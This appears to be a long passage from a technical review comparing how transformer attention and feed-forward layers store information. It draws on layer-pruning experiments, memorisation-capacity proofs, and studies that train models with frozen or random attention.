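The expanded journal version, *Uncovering the Redundancy in Transformers via a Unified Study of Layer Dropping* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026), reports that Llama-3-70B lost only 1.8% of its performance and ran 43.4% faster without half of its attention layers. Dropping feed-forward layers severely damaged the models' ability to tell tokens apart. *Attention Is All You Need but You Don’t Need All of It* had also found a small loss in Llama-2-13B, whose performance fell by 0.9% on average without a third of its attention layers.

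The 2026 version adds the finding that, by this importance score, attention layers already look redundant in untrained models with random weights. Three factors keep their changes to the stream small: sparse attention patterns, token vectors that have become too alike, and the low magnitude of attention outputs. Averaging alone can produce low magnitudes. The average of 100 unrelated vectors of length 1 has a length of about 0.1, and adding it at right angles to a stream of length 1 gives a cosine of 0.995 and an importance of 0.005. Adding a single vector of length 1 would give an importance of 0.29. Because the score is already low before training, a low score afterwards is poor evidence that training failed to find useful patterns.

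Using public checkpoints of the language model MAP-Neo-7B, He and colleagues found that the importance of its feed-forward layers rose gradually during training, while that of its attention layers changed much more slowly. This fits the view that feed-forward layers accumulate more over time, although the importance score doesn't show whether they accumulate stored examples or general rules.

The damage from removing feed-forward layers also depends on which layers are removed. In the 2024 experiments, Mistral-7B still scored 61.7% on MMLU without four of its feed-forward layers, compared with 62.5% for the full model. In experiments by Siddiqui and colleagues the same year, the model's score fell below 30% after four were removed. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues, 2026) cites the second result as a reason for not testing feed-forward removal, so it adds evidence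 only about removing attention. A likely factor is whether the removed layers include a few critical ones. Sok and colleagues spare the last block because earlier work found that removing its feed-forward layer can be catastrophic.

Tropeano and colleagues removed up to 16 attention layers from five models of the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Accuracy often held up, but the models' confidence became a less reliable guide to whether they were right. Removing one attention layer from Llama-2-7B raised its accuracy at classifying film reviews from 62.3% to 78.0%. A gain of that size more likely reflects a shift in which answer the model favours than better understanding, and similar shifts could go unnoticed when accuracy stays steady.

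For some tasks, removing attention layers does more damage than removing feed-forward layers. *Making Large Language Models Efficient Dense Retrievers* (2025) examined E5-Mistral, a language model adapted to turn texts into vectors for search. Removing 16 attention layers brought its scores close to zero on several datasets, while removing 16 feed-forward layers left it moderately effective on many. A search model has to combine the information in a whole passage into one vector, which probably explains why it needs attention in so many layers.

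Attention needs much more computation as texts get longer, which gives engineers a reason to prefer pruning it that is unrelated to memorisation. *GatePrune* (2025), which removes attention layers without using any data, cites this as a motive. Studies of attention pruning are therefore more common than the scientific question alone would explain.

### Shared keys and values, and counting weights

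Most of these comparisons count layers, but the two kinds of layer differ in size, and the difference is larger in newer models. Many models now use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values but have their own queries. In Qwen3-4B, each layer has 32 query heads and eight sets of keys and values, so four heads share each set. The heads in a group can still attend to different tokens, but they can't hold separate copies of the same value weights. Sok and colleagues suggest that this reduced duplication leaves each head with more work to do. Pruning a single head also saves less, because the shared weights can be removed only when the whole group is.

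As counted earlier, attention holds about a third of a block's weights when each head has its own keys and values. Grouped-query attention shares them between heads, and *LILA* (2026), a paper on pruning feed-forward units, reports that removing all attention from such models saves at most about 17% of the weights.

The 2024 results of He and colleagues look different once this is taken into account. The table combines the average scores they reported on eight tests with weight counts calculated from the models' published dimensions. It pairs removals as closely as the reported results allow. Figures in brackets are billions of weights removed.

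| Model (full score) | Feed-forward layers removed | Score | Attention layers removed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B (68.2) | 4 (0.85) | 66.9 | 8 (0.84) | 68.1 |
| Llama-2-13B (68.2) | 8 (1.70) | 61.9 | 16 (1.68) | 66.1 |
| Mistral-7B (70.3) | 4 (0.70) | 66.9 | 12 (0.50) | 67.3 |
| Llama-2-70B (73.9) | 4 (2.82) | 73.2 | 16 (2.42) | 73.8 |
| Llama-2-70B (73.9) | 8 (5.64) | 72.5 | 40 (6.04) | 71.5 |
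| Llama-2-70B (73.9) | 16 (11.27) | 65.9 | 48 (7.25) | 66.9 |

Llama-2-13B has separate keys and values for every head, and removing its attention layers clearly does less harm per weight than removing its feed-forward layers. The other two models share keys and values among heads, and in them this difference mostly disappears. Mistral-7B lost slightly more per weight when attention layers were removed than when feed-forward layers were. Removing 32 attention layers, or 4.8 billion weights, from Llama-2-70B lowered its score by only 0.1 points, but beyond that, removing attention did at least as much harm per weight as removing feed-forward layers.

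More recently, Sok and colleagues tested Gemma-3-4B by removing the same number of parameters in different ways. Removing 12.5% of the model's parameters from attention alone took out 23 of the 34 attention layers, and the multiple-choice average fell to 33.1%, close to guessing. Removing the same amount as four whole blocks left the average at 58.9%. They did not remove feed-forward layers alone, so the test gives only indirect evidence about those layers. It does show that attention in such a model doesn't have many spare weights.

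An older result gives the strongest support for the idea that attention is dispensable. In *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022) pruned OPT-66B, a language model with separate keys and values for every head. Across 14 tasks, they could remove about 70% of its heads with little loss, but only about 20% of its feed-forward layers. These were roughly 15.7 billion of 21.7 billion attention weights and 8.5 billion of 43.4 billion feed-forward weights. They could therefore remove nearly twice as many attention weights as feed-forward weights, even though the model has half as many. In BERT, by contrast, at least as many feed-forward weights as attention weights could be removed.

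However, Bansal and colleagues removed feed-forward weights in much larger blocks than attention weights. They could choose among 4,608 heads but only 64 feed-forward layers, each with 36,864 hidden units that had to be kept or removed together. With a finer selection, they could probably have removed more feed-forward weights safely. They also chose which heads to remove separately for each task. When they chose the heads using one reading task and tested on two others, accuracy barely changed with half the heads removed but dropped sharply with 70% removed.

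Many heads that the tasks did not need had still learned to copy. Bansal and colleagues gave the model repeated strings of random tokens and scored each head on its ability to copy. As they removed heads from least to most important, the model's total copying score fell quickly and steadily.

### Training without feed-forward layers

All these experiments remove parts from models that had learned to rely on them. Ndubuaku, Mosoyan and colleagues (2026) instead trained small models from scratch, with and without feed-forward layers, on up to 105 billion tokens of mostly synthetic text (*A Controlled Study of Attention-Only Transformers*). They measured loss in nats, which makes it the natural logarithm of perplexity.

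The attention-only model had 20 layers and 24 million parameters. Adding feed-forward layers to the same 20 attention layers gave a standard model with 87 million parameters and a loss 0.47 nats lower, so leaving them out raised perplexity by about 60%. A standard model that needed the same amount of computation as the attention-only model had a loss 0.26 nats lower. But a standard model with the same number of parameters, which allowed only four blocks, had a loss just 0.0055 nats lower, a difference of about 0.6% in perplexity. That last figure comes from two pairs of runs. In a third pair, the standard model became unstable near the end and did worse than the attention-only model.

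On this evidence, much of the harm from deleting feed-forward layers comes from losing their parameters. The remaining gap was concentrated where the text provides little useful information and the model must rely on what is stored in its weights. Ndubuaku and colleagues therefore predicted a wider gap on ordinary educational web text, and measured 0.040 nats there.

Their earlier prediction that the attention-only model would fall furthest behind on answers to memorisation exercises was wrong. After the longest training, it was slightly ahead on those answers. Both models had seen nearly all of the documents containing them about one and a half times. In standard models, the query and key weights settled within the first quarter of training, while the weights that carry content kept developing. Without feed-forward layers, that later development moved to the output weights of attention,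 which suggests that the information was stored there.

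## How many examples attention can store, in proofs and small models

The attention-only models of Ndubuaku and colleagues recalled memorised answers about as well as standard ones, so attention weights can store information. The capacity claim is that attention weights store fewer arbitrary examples than the same number of feed-forward weights. Some researchers have tested this by constructing weights that fit any set of labels, though a construction doesn't show that training would find such weights. Others have trained small models on more and more examples until the models could fit no more.

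### A share of the examples for each head

Mahdavi, Liao and Thrampoulidis (2023), in *Memorization Capacity of Multi-Head Attention in Transformers*, studied a single attention layer with no feed-forward layer after it. Each of their training examples has n context tokens, one query token and an arbitrary label, which can be a number or a vector. They prove that a layer with H heads of width $d_h$ can fit any labels on

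$$N = H\,\big(\min(n, d_h) - 1\big) + 1$$

examples, given three assumptions. The context length n must be smaller than the model's width d. Within each example, the context vectors must be linearly independent, which means that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Across the training set, any n of the query vectors must be linearly independent too.

The base translation model has a width of 512 and eight heads of width 64 in each layer. With 32 context tokens, one such layer is guaranteed to be able to store 8 × 31 + 1 = 249 examples. With 100 context tokens, the head width becomes the limit and the guarantee is 8 × 63 + 1 = 505 examples. Doubling the number of heads to 16 raises it to 1,009.

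The proof starts by fixing the query and key weights, which determine how each head averages the context vectors in each example. Joining the averages from all the heads gives one long vector per example. If these vectors are linearly independent, the linear equations for turning each one into its label have a solution, so some set of value and output weights will produce all the labels.

To get independent vectors, Mahdavi and colleagues add heads one at a time and make each new head responsible for $\min(n, d_h) - 1$ new examples. The new head also produces an output for every older example, however, and this could spoil the independence that the earlier heads achieved. They avoid the problem by splitting the head's combined query-key matrix into two parts:

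$$W = W^* + c\,W^+$$

$W^+$ gives every token in the new examples a score of zero, so $W^*$ alone sets the attention patterns there. In the older examples $W^+$ gives each token a different score, which is multiplied by a large number c. Suppose three tokens in an older example score 1, 0.5 and 0 under $W^+$, and c is 20. The scores become 20, 10 and 0, and the softmax puts 99.995% of the weight on the first token. Even if $W^*$ shifts each score by up to 2, that token keeps more than 99.7%. Because the softmax is saturated on the older examples, $W^*$ barely changes the head's output there. In this proof, saturation keeps one head's memories from disturbing another's, although it can stall training.

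A head can store one example fewer than $\min(n, d_h)$ because its attention weights must sum to one. If the context is a single token that is the same in every example, each head can only copy that token, so the layer gives the same output for every query however many heads it has. Mahdavi and colleagues also prove that when all examples share one context, no choice of query and key weights gives more than $H(n-1)+1$ independent vectors, so this method of proof can't establish a larger capacity.

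The layer uses its weights much more efficiently when each label contains many numbers. If each label is a single number, the layer that fits 505 examples uses over 1,000 query and key weights per stored number. With eight heads as wide as the model, 511 context tokens and labels of 512 numbers each, the layer stores about 2.1 million numbers in about 6.6 million weights. A layer can't store more arbitrary real numbers than it has weights, so this is within a factor of about three of the maximum.

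Mahdavi and colleagues compare attention with a two-layer feed-forward network that receives all the tokens of an example joined end to end. For single-number labels and data that meet the same assumptions, they prove that this network, with m hidden units, can fit at most $(n+1)m + m + 1$ examples in the worst case. With n = 32 context tokens of width 512, an attention layer with eight heads of width 32 has about 267,000 weights and fits at least 249 examples. A feed-forward network with 16 hidden units has about 270,000 weights and fits at most 545. Because 249 is a minimum and 545 a maximum, the figures don't show which network can fit more examples, but they rule out a large advantage for the feed-forward network.

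This holds only for ordinary networks, in which every hidden unit has its own input weights. In the proof by Zhang and colleagues, the hidden units all share one set of input weights, and that network could fit the same 249 examples with about 17,400 weights. The feed-forward layer inside a transformer is unlike both networks. It receives one token at a time, so it could not distinguish two texts ending in the same token unless attention had already brought in some of the context.

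The theorem's assumptions suit images better than text. Mahdavi and colleagues checked them on 2,000 ImageNet photographs in a vision transformer, which cuts each picture into patches and treats them as tokens. The context vectors were independent from the start, but the query vectors were not, because the model uses the same special query token for every picture. One attention layer fixed this, even with random weights, because it mixed information from each picture into the query. In text, many examples end in the same word, which can give them identical query vectors. If even two query vectors are identical, the general form of the theorem guarantees only one memorised example, however many heads there are, unless an earlier layer has made the vectors different.

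Mahdavi and colleagues also trained attention layers of width 64 on random vectors with labels from 100 classes. The share of examples memorised rose linearly with the number of heads until it levelled off near the top. It also rose with context length. Making the heads wider than the context length brought no further improvement, as the formula predicts.

### Texts of any length

*Memorization in Attention-only Transformers* proves that one attention layer in a language model can store $Hd_h + d$ associations between a text and its next token, with no restriction on context length. The table compares the two guarantees for eight heads of width 64 in a model of width 512.

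| Context tokens | Mahdavi and colleagues | *Memorization in Attention-only Transformers* |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 1,024 |
| 32 | 249 | 1,024 |
| 100 | 505 | 1,024 |
| 1,000 | no guarantee | 1,024 |

The restriction matters in practice. GPT-2, for example, can process 1,024 tokens but has a width of only 768 in its smallest version.

The extra d in the formula comes from the residual stream, which adds the last token's own vector to the output and so acts like another head of width d. The higher guarantee also depends on choosing the token and position vectors to suit the proof. Their components satisfy no polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, which ensures that different texts produce independent attention outputs, but a computer can only approximate such numbers.

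Trained models exceed this guarantee. In the paper's experiments, one-layer models with a vocabulary of 50 tokens were trained to predict the right next token for each of the 2,500 possible pairs. With 20 heads of width 10 in a model of width 10, the guarantee is 210 pairs, or about 10% accuracy including lucky guesses. The trained models' accuracy rose linearly with the number of heads, but much faster than the guarantee did. It also rose with the square of the head width, although the number of weights rises only in proportion to the width. The paper attributes this to the greater variety of attention patterns that wider heads can produce. If so, the query and key weights also add to what attention can memorise, even though they only determine how much weight a head gives each token.

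The paper still concludes that feed-forward layers would memorise more than attention if optimisation were no obstacle. Its comparison can't confirm this, because the feed-forward model had not finished learning.

### Attention identifies the text and feed-forward layers label it

Complete transformers can store examples with far fewer weights. Kajitsuka and Sato (2024), in *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers*, prove that, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, about $\sqrt{N}$ weights are enough to store one label for each of N texts, or about 1,000 weights for a million texts. This number hardly depends on the length of the texts. The proof assumes that different token vectors are at least some minimum distance apart, and that the model's width d is not much larger than $\sqrt{N}$.

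Their construction has three parts:

1. A feed-forward network converts each token into a number.
2. A single attention head with query and key weights of zero averages these numbers over the whole text.
3. A second feed-forward network converts the average, together with the last token, into the label.

Suppose the feed-forward network assigns 1 to "cat", 10 to "dog" and 100 to "bird". A three-word text with two cats and a dog totals 12 and averages 4, while one with a cat and two dogs totals 21 and averages 7. The average therefore identifies the text, except for its word order. Two texts with the same words and the same last word must have the same label unless the token vectors also encode position.

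Attention "identifies" a text by producing a different number for each text, and the feed-forward layers "label" it by storing which label belongs to which number. The attention head weights every token equally instead of learning which ones to attend to. The numbers it averages also come from a feed-forward network, so that network helps identify the text too. Still, a feed-forward network alone would need separate input weights for every position in the text, or 51,200 for 100 tokens of width 512, to read the text without losing information.

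To store a million yes-or-no labels, which contain a million bits of information, each of 1,000 weights must hold about 1,000 bits. Ordinary models use 16 or 32 bits per weight. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2025) point out in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* that training can't find such solutions at realistic precision.

Kajitsuka and Sato then consider models that must learn a separate label for every token in every text. With N texts of n tokens each, about $\sqrt{nN}$ weights are enough, which is about 10,000 for a million texts of 100 tokens. They also prove that a transformer can't do this with many fewer weights if it uses hardmax, a simplified form of attention in which each head attends only to the highest-scoring token, or equally to tied ones. Whether a transformer with softmax attention could use many fewer is an open question.

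Since about $\sqrt{N}$ weights are enough to tell the texts apart, Kajitsuka and Sato conclude that the bottleneck is the feed-forward layers' ability to attach labels to tokens. The theorem is weaker than that conclusion, because it sets a minimum only for the total number of weights in the transformer, whichever layers they are in. There are also now 100 million labels to store instead of one million, and any kind of layer would need more weights to store them.

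*Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* suggests that the same division of labour may arise in training. On this account, larger models learn faster because more information passes from the heads to the feed-forward layer.

### Storing facts in value weights or feed-forward weights

Nichani and colleagues show that attention can also do the labelling. They treat a weight matrix as an associative memory, which links each input vector to an output vector. Let $e_x$ be the vector for input x and $u_{f(x)}$ the vector for its correct answer, all random and of length 1. To store the links, add up one small matrix for each:

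$$W = \sum_x u_{f(x)}\, e_x^{\top}, \qquad W e_x = u_{f(x)} + \sum_{x' \neq x} (e_{x'} \cdot e_x)\, u_{f(x')}$$

Multiplying by $e_x$ returns the right answer plus interference from every other link. The interference is small because random vectors with many components are nearly perpendicular. With d = 512 and 2,000 links, the right answer scores about 1 and a typical wrong answer scores within about 0.1 of zero. Exactly perpendicular vectors would remove the interference, but only 512 of them fit in 512 dimensions.

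If every input has a different answer, a d × d matrix can store about $d^2$ links between inputs and answers, ignoring logarithmic factors. A feed-forward layer with m hidden units can store about $md$. The value and output matrices of a head of width $d_h$ act together as one d × d matrix of rank at most $d_h$, and can store about $d\,d_h$. In all three cases, the number of links grows in proportion to the number of weights.

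These memories need only a few bits per weight, and one step of gradient descent can produce the d × d version. So they are much closer to what a real model might learn than Kajitsuka and Sato's construction is, although they use more weights. When Nichani and colleagues trained a linear memory and a feed-forward memory, the number of links each could store with at least 99% accuracy grew as predicted.

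Their second task comes closer to recalling facts from text. Each text contains a subject, such as France, and a relation, such as "capital", among irrelevant tokens, and the model must give the answer. No two relations share an answer. Nichani and colleagues give two ways for a one-layer transformer to do this:

- With the facts in attention, one head finds "France" and adds the vectors of every answer connected with France, such as its capital and its president. Another head finds "capital" and adds the vectors of every capital city. Only Paris is in both sums, so it gets the highest score.
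- With the facts in the feed-forward layer, the heads copy the vectors for "France" and "capital" unchanged, and the feed-forward layer looks up the pair.

The main requirements for S subjects, R relations and at most D possible answers per relation are as follows, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

| Requirement | Facts in attention | Facts in the feed-forward layer |
|---|---|---|
| Combined width of all heads | S + R | S + R |
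| Width of the model | the larger of R and D | grows only logarithmically |
| Width × hidden units in the feed-forward layer | no feed-forward layer | S × R |

With 1,000 subjects, 100 relations and 100 possible answers to each, there are 100,000 facts. The attention-only version needs a combined head width of 1,100 and a model width of 100, which gives 440,000 attention weights, or 4.4 per fact. With only 10 relations there are 10,000 facts, but the model must still be 100 wide, so it needs about 40 weights per fact. Attention therefore stores facts efficiently when there are at least as many relations as possible answers to each, but needs many more weights per fact when there are far fewer relations. The feed-forward version avoids this increase because it looks up each pair of subject and relation directly.

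Nichani and colleagues tested this trade-off on 1,024 facts, made from 32 subjects and 32 relations, with eight possible answers per relation. Trained models got nearly all of the facts right with either a small feed-forward layer and large attention or the reverse. But attention still needed a minimum size, because only attention can pick out the subject and relation. Across models of many shapes, the number of facts stored grew in proportion to the total number of weights, which suggests that trained models can use both parts as memory at once.

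This is strong evidence against the idea that attention can store little. But the theorems leave out constant factors, so they don't show that the two parts have equal capacity. One could still store twice as much as the other.

A feed-forward memory may also get an inexact query. If an attention head puts 90% of its weight on the right token, the other 10% mixes in vectors from irrelevant tokens. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) proves that a transformer block's storage capacity still grows at the best possible rate, as long as this noise stays within a fixed limit. The worst-case noise depends on how much irrelevant text surrounds the fact, so a feed-forward layer's useful capacity depends partly on how well attention selects the right token.

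### Small models that disagree

In *Empirical Capacity Model for Self-Attention Neural Networks*, Härmä, Pietrasik and Wilbik (2024) trained small transformers on synthetic sequences from a vocabulary of 128 tokens. They counted a sequence as memorised if the model predicted its last token correctly from all the others. In models with two layers of two heads each, they compared normal training with training in which the feed-forward layers passed their input through unchanged.

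The versions with and without working feed-forward layers memorised the same number of sequences at small model widths. At larger widths, the version without them seemed to do slightly better. Härmä and colleagues conclude that attention did the memorising, and suspect that the full model would have needed more training to catch up. They held the input embeddings and the final output matrix fixed, so these could not have stored the sequences.

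The number of heads also mattered. For sequences of 64 tokens, their fitted formula gives a capacity of 1,600 sequences for a two-head model with two million weights, and 3,300 for a four-head model of the same size.

When one-layer transformers must learn a random label for each pair of tokens, switching components on and off shows that the feed-forward layer matters most and is responsible for roughly half of the pairs learned. Replacing learned attention with a plain average of the two tokens does no harm and often helps. Learned attention can reproduce that average exactly, so when it does worse, the cause must be a difficulty in training.

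The length of the input probably explains much of the disagreement. A head's attention weights sum to one, so its attention pattern has only one free number with two tokens and 63 with 64 tokens. The guarantee in Mahdavi and colleagues' theorem grows similarly, by only one example per head for two context tokens and by up to 63 for 64. Random pairs therefore leave little room to store examples in attention patterns.

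The layers also differ in size, which matters because switching off a component removes its weights. Härmä and colleagues made each head 128 wide regardless of the model's width. In a model less than 128 wide, two such heads have more weights than a feed-forward layer with the usual fourfold inner width, so removing the feed-forward layer takes away less than half of a block's weights. *Memorization in Attention-only Transformers* also used pairs of tokens, but it gave both models the same number of weights, and attention did better within the training time allowed.

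Attention-only models also store word sequences when trained on ordinary text. Elhage and colleagues found that heads in one-layer models learn "skip-trigrams", in which an earlier word and the current word together suggest the next one. For example, "keep" suggests "mind" if the current word is "in", and "bay" if it is "at". A head's output after attending to "keep" does not depend on the current word, so a head that promotes both phrases also promotes the mistakes "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". Other heads can correct this by adding evidence from the current word, much as the two heads in the "France" example combine their scores. Phrases like these recur in many texts, so storing them is not memorisation in the strict sense.

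### When there are too few heads

*The Effect of Attention Head Count on Transformer Approximation* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower bound concerning how many heads a task needs. It covers tasks in which a one-layer transformer must extract D separate features from a list and combine them. For example, D = 2 when the task is to add the largest number in a list to the smallest.

With D heads, each can extract one feature, and a head width of two is enough. The number of feed-forward weights needed then grows as a fixed power of 1/ε, where ε is the largest error allowed, and the power does not depend on the length of the list. With only s heads, where s is less than D, the number of feed-forward weights must grow at least as fast as

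$$\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^{k}, \qquad k = \frac{T/4 - s - D + 1}{(w+1)s + 1} - 1$$

where T is the length of the list and w is the width of each head. For the largest-plus-smallest task with one head of width two, k is 4.75 for a list of 100 numbers and 11 for a list of 200. If the allowed error is 0.1, the minimum rises from about 56,000 weights to 100 billion, leaving out a constant factor. The growth is exponential in the length of the list.

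The proof relies on the fact that, with too few heads, at least one feature is determined by a part of the list that no head concentrates on. Yu and colleagues can then construct two lists that need clearly different answers but produce almost the same attention output. To separate them, the feed-forward network must respond very steeply to a tiny difference, and because the proof limits the size of each weight, it needs a great many weights to do so.

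Wider heads weaken the bound considerably. With one head of width 64, k is negative for lists shorter than 272 items, so the theorem sets no useful minimum. If a single head is wide enough to hold the entire list, the feed-forward layers can do the rest efficiently. The theorem also covers only one layer, without layer norm. For deeper models, Yu and colleagues conjecture that the total number of heads across all layers must be at least D.

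In their experiments, models had to find four different maxima in a list and add them up. As predicted, errors grew with the length of the list when models had fewer than four heads, but length made little difference when they had four or more. A two-layer model that searched for the right passage among several showed a similar change at around 12 heads, and a four-layer image classifier did at around 10. Nobody knows the true number of features in those two tasks, so they are weaker evidence for the theorem.

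The bound concerns computing a function on any input, including new ones, and does not limit how many training examples attention can store. It bears more directly on the head-removal studies. If a task needs a certain number of heads, a model can lose the surplus with little harm, but its performance may fall sharply if it has fewer than that number. Michel and colleagues saw a similar pattern, although the theorem does not cover their models, which had many layers. Yu and colleagues suggest estimating the number of features in a task to decide how many heads to keep when pruning.

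## Training with attention frozen, and swapping parts between models

The proofs above establish what attention weights could store if training found the right values. Another way to separate the two kinds of layer is to stop one of them from learning and see what the model can still do. Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, trained small Llama-style transformers in four versions:

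- In the standard version, all the weights train.
- In Frozen-QK, the query and key weights keep their random starting values.
- In Frozen-MLP, the feed-forward weights keep their random starting values.
- In MixiT (short for "Mixing Transformer"), a table of random numbers replaces the attention patterns. It stays the same throughout training and for every text.

MixiT has no queries or keys. In a text of m tokens, the weight that token i gives to token j is

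$$a_{ij} = \delta_{ij} + r_{ij} - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{l=1}^{m} r_{il}$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if i and j are the same token and 0 otherwise, and each r is a small random number drawn once, before training. The weights sum to one, as in ordinary attention, but some of them can be negative.

The first term makes each token attend mainly to itself. Dong and colleagues included it because stacks of random layers tend to make the vectors of different tokens too similar. When only the embeddings and output matrix were trained, a transformer added ten-digit numbers perfectly with two layers but got only 23% right with 16 layers. MixiT scored 100% at both depths.

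### Looking things up with random attention

Two of the tasks require a model to find information in the text. In the retrieval task, the model reads up to 30 key-value pairs and then must give the value for one of the keys. In the repeated look-up task, it finds the previous occurrence of the current character, moves to the character after it, and repeats this up to 16 times. In "adcada", two look-ups lead from the final "a" to "d" and then to "c".

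The table gives the results, with perplexities calculated from the logarithms that Dong and colleagues report.

| Task | Standard | Frozen-MLP | Frozen-QK | MixiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, accuracy | 100% | 100% | 97.0% | 11.2% |
| Repeated look-up, accuracy | 99.99% | 99.89% | 96.7% | 48.6% |
| Wikipedia text, perplexity | 16.1 | not reported | 21.5 | 41.7 |
| Educational web text, perplexity | 21.1 | not reported | 23.6 | 59.1 |
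| Classifying Yelp reviews, accuracy | 90.6% | not reported | 90.9% | 92.6% |

MixiT failed completely at retrieval. A model that picked one of the listed values at random would score about 13%, since the lists contained from one to 30 pairs. MixiT did well on the reviews, where the mix of words is usually enough to tell whether the reviewer was pleased.

Frozen-QK came much closer to the standard model. Its perplexity was 34% higher on Wikipedia text and 12% higher on web text, which Dong and colleagues consider competitive. Its accuracy on the retrieval task fell sooner than the standard model's as the lists grew longer. The study doesn't give a language-modelling score for Frozen-MLP, so it can't show whether predicting text depends more on training the attention patterns or the feed-forward layers.

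### How frozen weights can produce useful patterns

Frozen-QK can still learn which tokens to attend to because the query and key weights are only part of an attention score. With $x_i$ and $x_j$ for the vectors of two tokens, the score is

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i\, W^Q (W^K)^{\top} x_j^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

Freezing $W^Q$ and $W^K$ fixes the matrix in the middle, but the token vectors on either side still depend on the text, and training can change them. Suppose the frozen matrix turns the current token's vector into (1, −1). Ignoring the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$, a token with the vector (0, 1) then scores −1 and one with (2, 0) scores 2. If the first token is the useful one, training can change its embedding to, say, (3, 0), raising its score to 3. In later layers, the value and feed-forward weights of earlier layers can also change the vectors.

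Dong and colleagues found that a two-layer Frozen-QK model had developed an induction head. In this mechanism, one head adds information about the previous token to each token's representation, and a head in a later layer uses that information to find what followed the current token when it last appeared.

MixiT can't do this, because the weight from the 30th token to the seventh is the same in every text, whether or not the seventh token holds the answer. Dong and colleagues also argue that MixiT's attention output is linear in the token vectors, so it can't approximate a non-linear function such as an induction head's. That argument covers only the attention layers, since the feed-forward layers after them are not linear. Kajitsuka and Sato's construction can label a million different texts with a plain average followed by a feed-forward network. Fixed mixing makes it hard to look things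 up, but a model can still use it to tell texts apart, which is enough to memorise them.

### Memorising with frozen parts

The memorisation task has 262,144 keys, each with a random value between 1 and 512. Each value takes 9 bits, so a model must store about 2.36 million bits to learn them all. The standard model, Frozen-QK and MixiT all reached 100% when settings were tuned separately for each. A large enough model can therefore memorise without trainable attention patterns. To see differences in capacity, Dong and colleagues also trained smaller models with two layers of four heads.

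| Version | Trainable weights | Accuracy | Bits per trainable weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 790,400 | 100% | 2.98 |
| Frozen-QK | 724,352 | 69% | 2.25 |
| MixiT | 724,736 | 67% | 2.18 |
| Frozen-MLP | 394,880 | 19% | 1.13 |

The paper's text swaps the bits per weight of Frozen-QK and Frozen-MLP, but the figures in its table agree with the accuracies and weight counts.

Dong and colleagues conclude that the feed-forward layers do most of the memorising, with help from attention. Freezing the feed-forward layers reduced memorisation the most, but it also froze 395,520 weights, six times as many as freezing the query and key weights did. The model lost 4.8 bits for each frozen feed-forward weight and 11 bits for each frozen query or key weight. The standard model might have been able to store more than the task contained, in which case the true difference per weight is even larger.

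The query and key weights don't necessarily hold the 11 bits themselves, because training them probably helps the other weights to store more. This is what Dong and colleagues mean when they say that attention and feed-forward layers collaborate. It would be fairer to freeze only 66,048 feed-forward weights and compare the losses, just as *Memorization in Attention-only Transformers* compares models of equal size.

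Frozen-MLP also does not measure how much attention can store by itself. The weight counts fit a model of width 128 with a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens. If so, about 262,000 of its trainable weights are in the embeddings and the output matrix, and only about 132,000 are in attention. The random feed-forward layers also keep adding their output to the residual stream, and attention has to compensate for it. Härmä and colleagues avoided this interference by letting the input pass through the feed-forward layers unchanged, and their models memorised about as well as complete ones.

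The short inputs may also have put attention at a disadvantage. Each key is probably a pair of tokens, since there are 512 × 512 keys, and a pair leaves little room to store examples in attention patterns.

An earlier version of the study was titled *Attention Retrieves, MLP Memorizes*. The retrieval scores support the first claim well, but the memorisation scores are weaker evidence for the second.

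### How many frozen heads a task needs

Dong and colleagues prove that one attention layer with random query and key weights, followed by a feed-forward layer, can approximate any continuous function of a text whose output at each token depends only on the tokens up to that point. Each frozen head supplies a different mixture of the tokens, and the trained weights combine these mixtures. The proof does not establish how many heads are needed. More heads helped MixiT with addition and with checking whether brackets balance, probably because each head mixes the tokens differently.

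*Attention Learning is Needed to Efficiently Learn Parity Function* (Han and Ghoshdastidar, 2025) shows that the number can be large for one task. The input is a string of n bits, and the label is whether k particular bits contain an odd or even number of ones. The model isn't told which k bits matter. The paper's transformer has one attention layer, averages the outputs of its heads and passes the average to a feed-forward network.

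k trained heads are enough, one for each bit that matters. The model has 18k + 2 parameters however long the string is, or 56 when three bits matter. A feed-forward network that receives the whole string needs at least on the order of n parameters to learn the task, because it needs a connection to every bit that might matter.

Frozen heads do much worse. If m heads have fixed attention weights and only the feed-forward network trains, then for some choice of the relevant bits

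$$\text{loss} \;\geq\; \left(1 - \frac{2m}{2^{\lceil (n-1)/5m \rceil}}\right)\left(1 - \frac{5m^2}{n}\,\|\alpha\|\,\|\beta\|\right)^2$$

where $\|\alpha\|$ and $\|\beta\|$ measure the size of the output and hidden weights of the feed-forward network. A model that always outputs zero has a loss of 1. The bound applies while the second bracket is positive.

With 10,000 bits, ten frozen heads and two weight sizes that multiply to 1, the first bracket is almost exactly 1 and the loss is at least 0.90. The bound would fall to zero only if the product of the weight sizes rose to 20, or the number of heads to about 45. If each head attends to only a single token, the number of frozen heads must grow in proportion to the length of the string, whatever network comes after them.

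The proof relies on a bit that gets little attention from any of the frozen heads. Each head ranks the positions in a fixed order, so with only a few heads, some position ranks low in all of them. In the example, every head gives that position less than 0.5% of its attention on nearly all strings. If the bit there is one of the relevant ones, flipping it should reverse the label but barely changes the feed-forward network's input. The network's output can change enough to reverse the label only if its weights are large.

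This is consistent with the good results of Frozen-QK. The theorem also fixes the token and position vectors, so the heads can't redirect their attention. In Frozen-QK they could, because Dong and colleagues trained the embeddings and the layers below.

The positive result for trained heads also has limits. Han and Ghoshdastidar choose the feed-forward weights in advance to suit the task, and assume attention so sharp that each head practically selects one token. They prove that gradient descent then finds the right bits, but the progress they can guarantee per step halves with every bit added to the string. The result shows that trained attention needs few weights for this task, but leaves open whether it learns quickly, since parity is notoriously hard to learn by gradient descent. The task also has a general rule, so it tests whether attention can find the relevant tokens and involves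 no memorisation.

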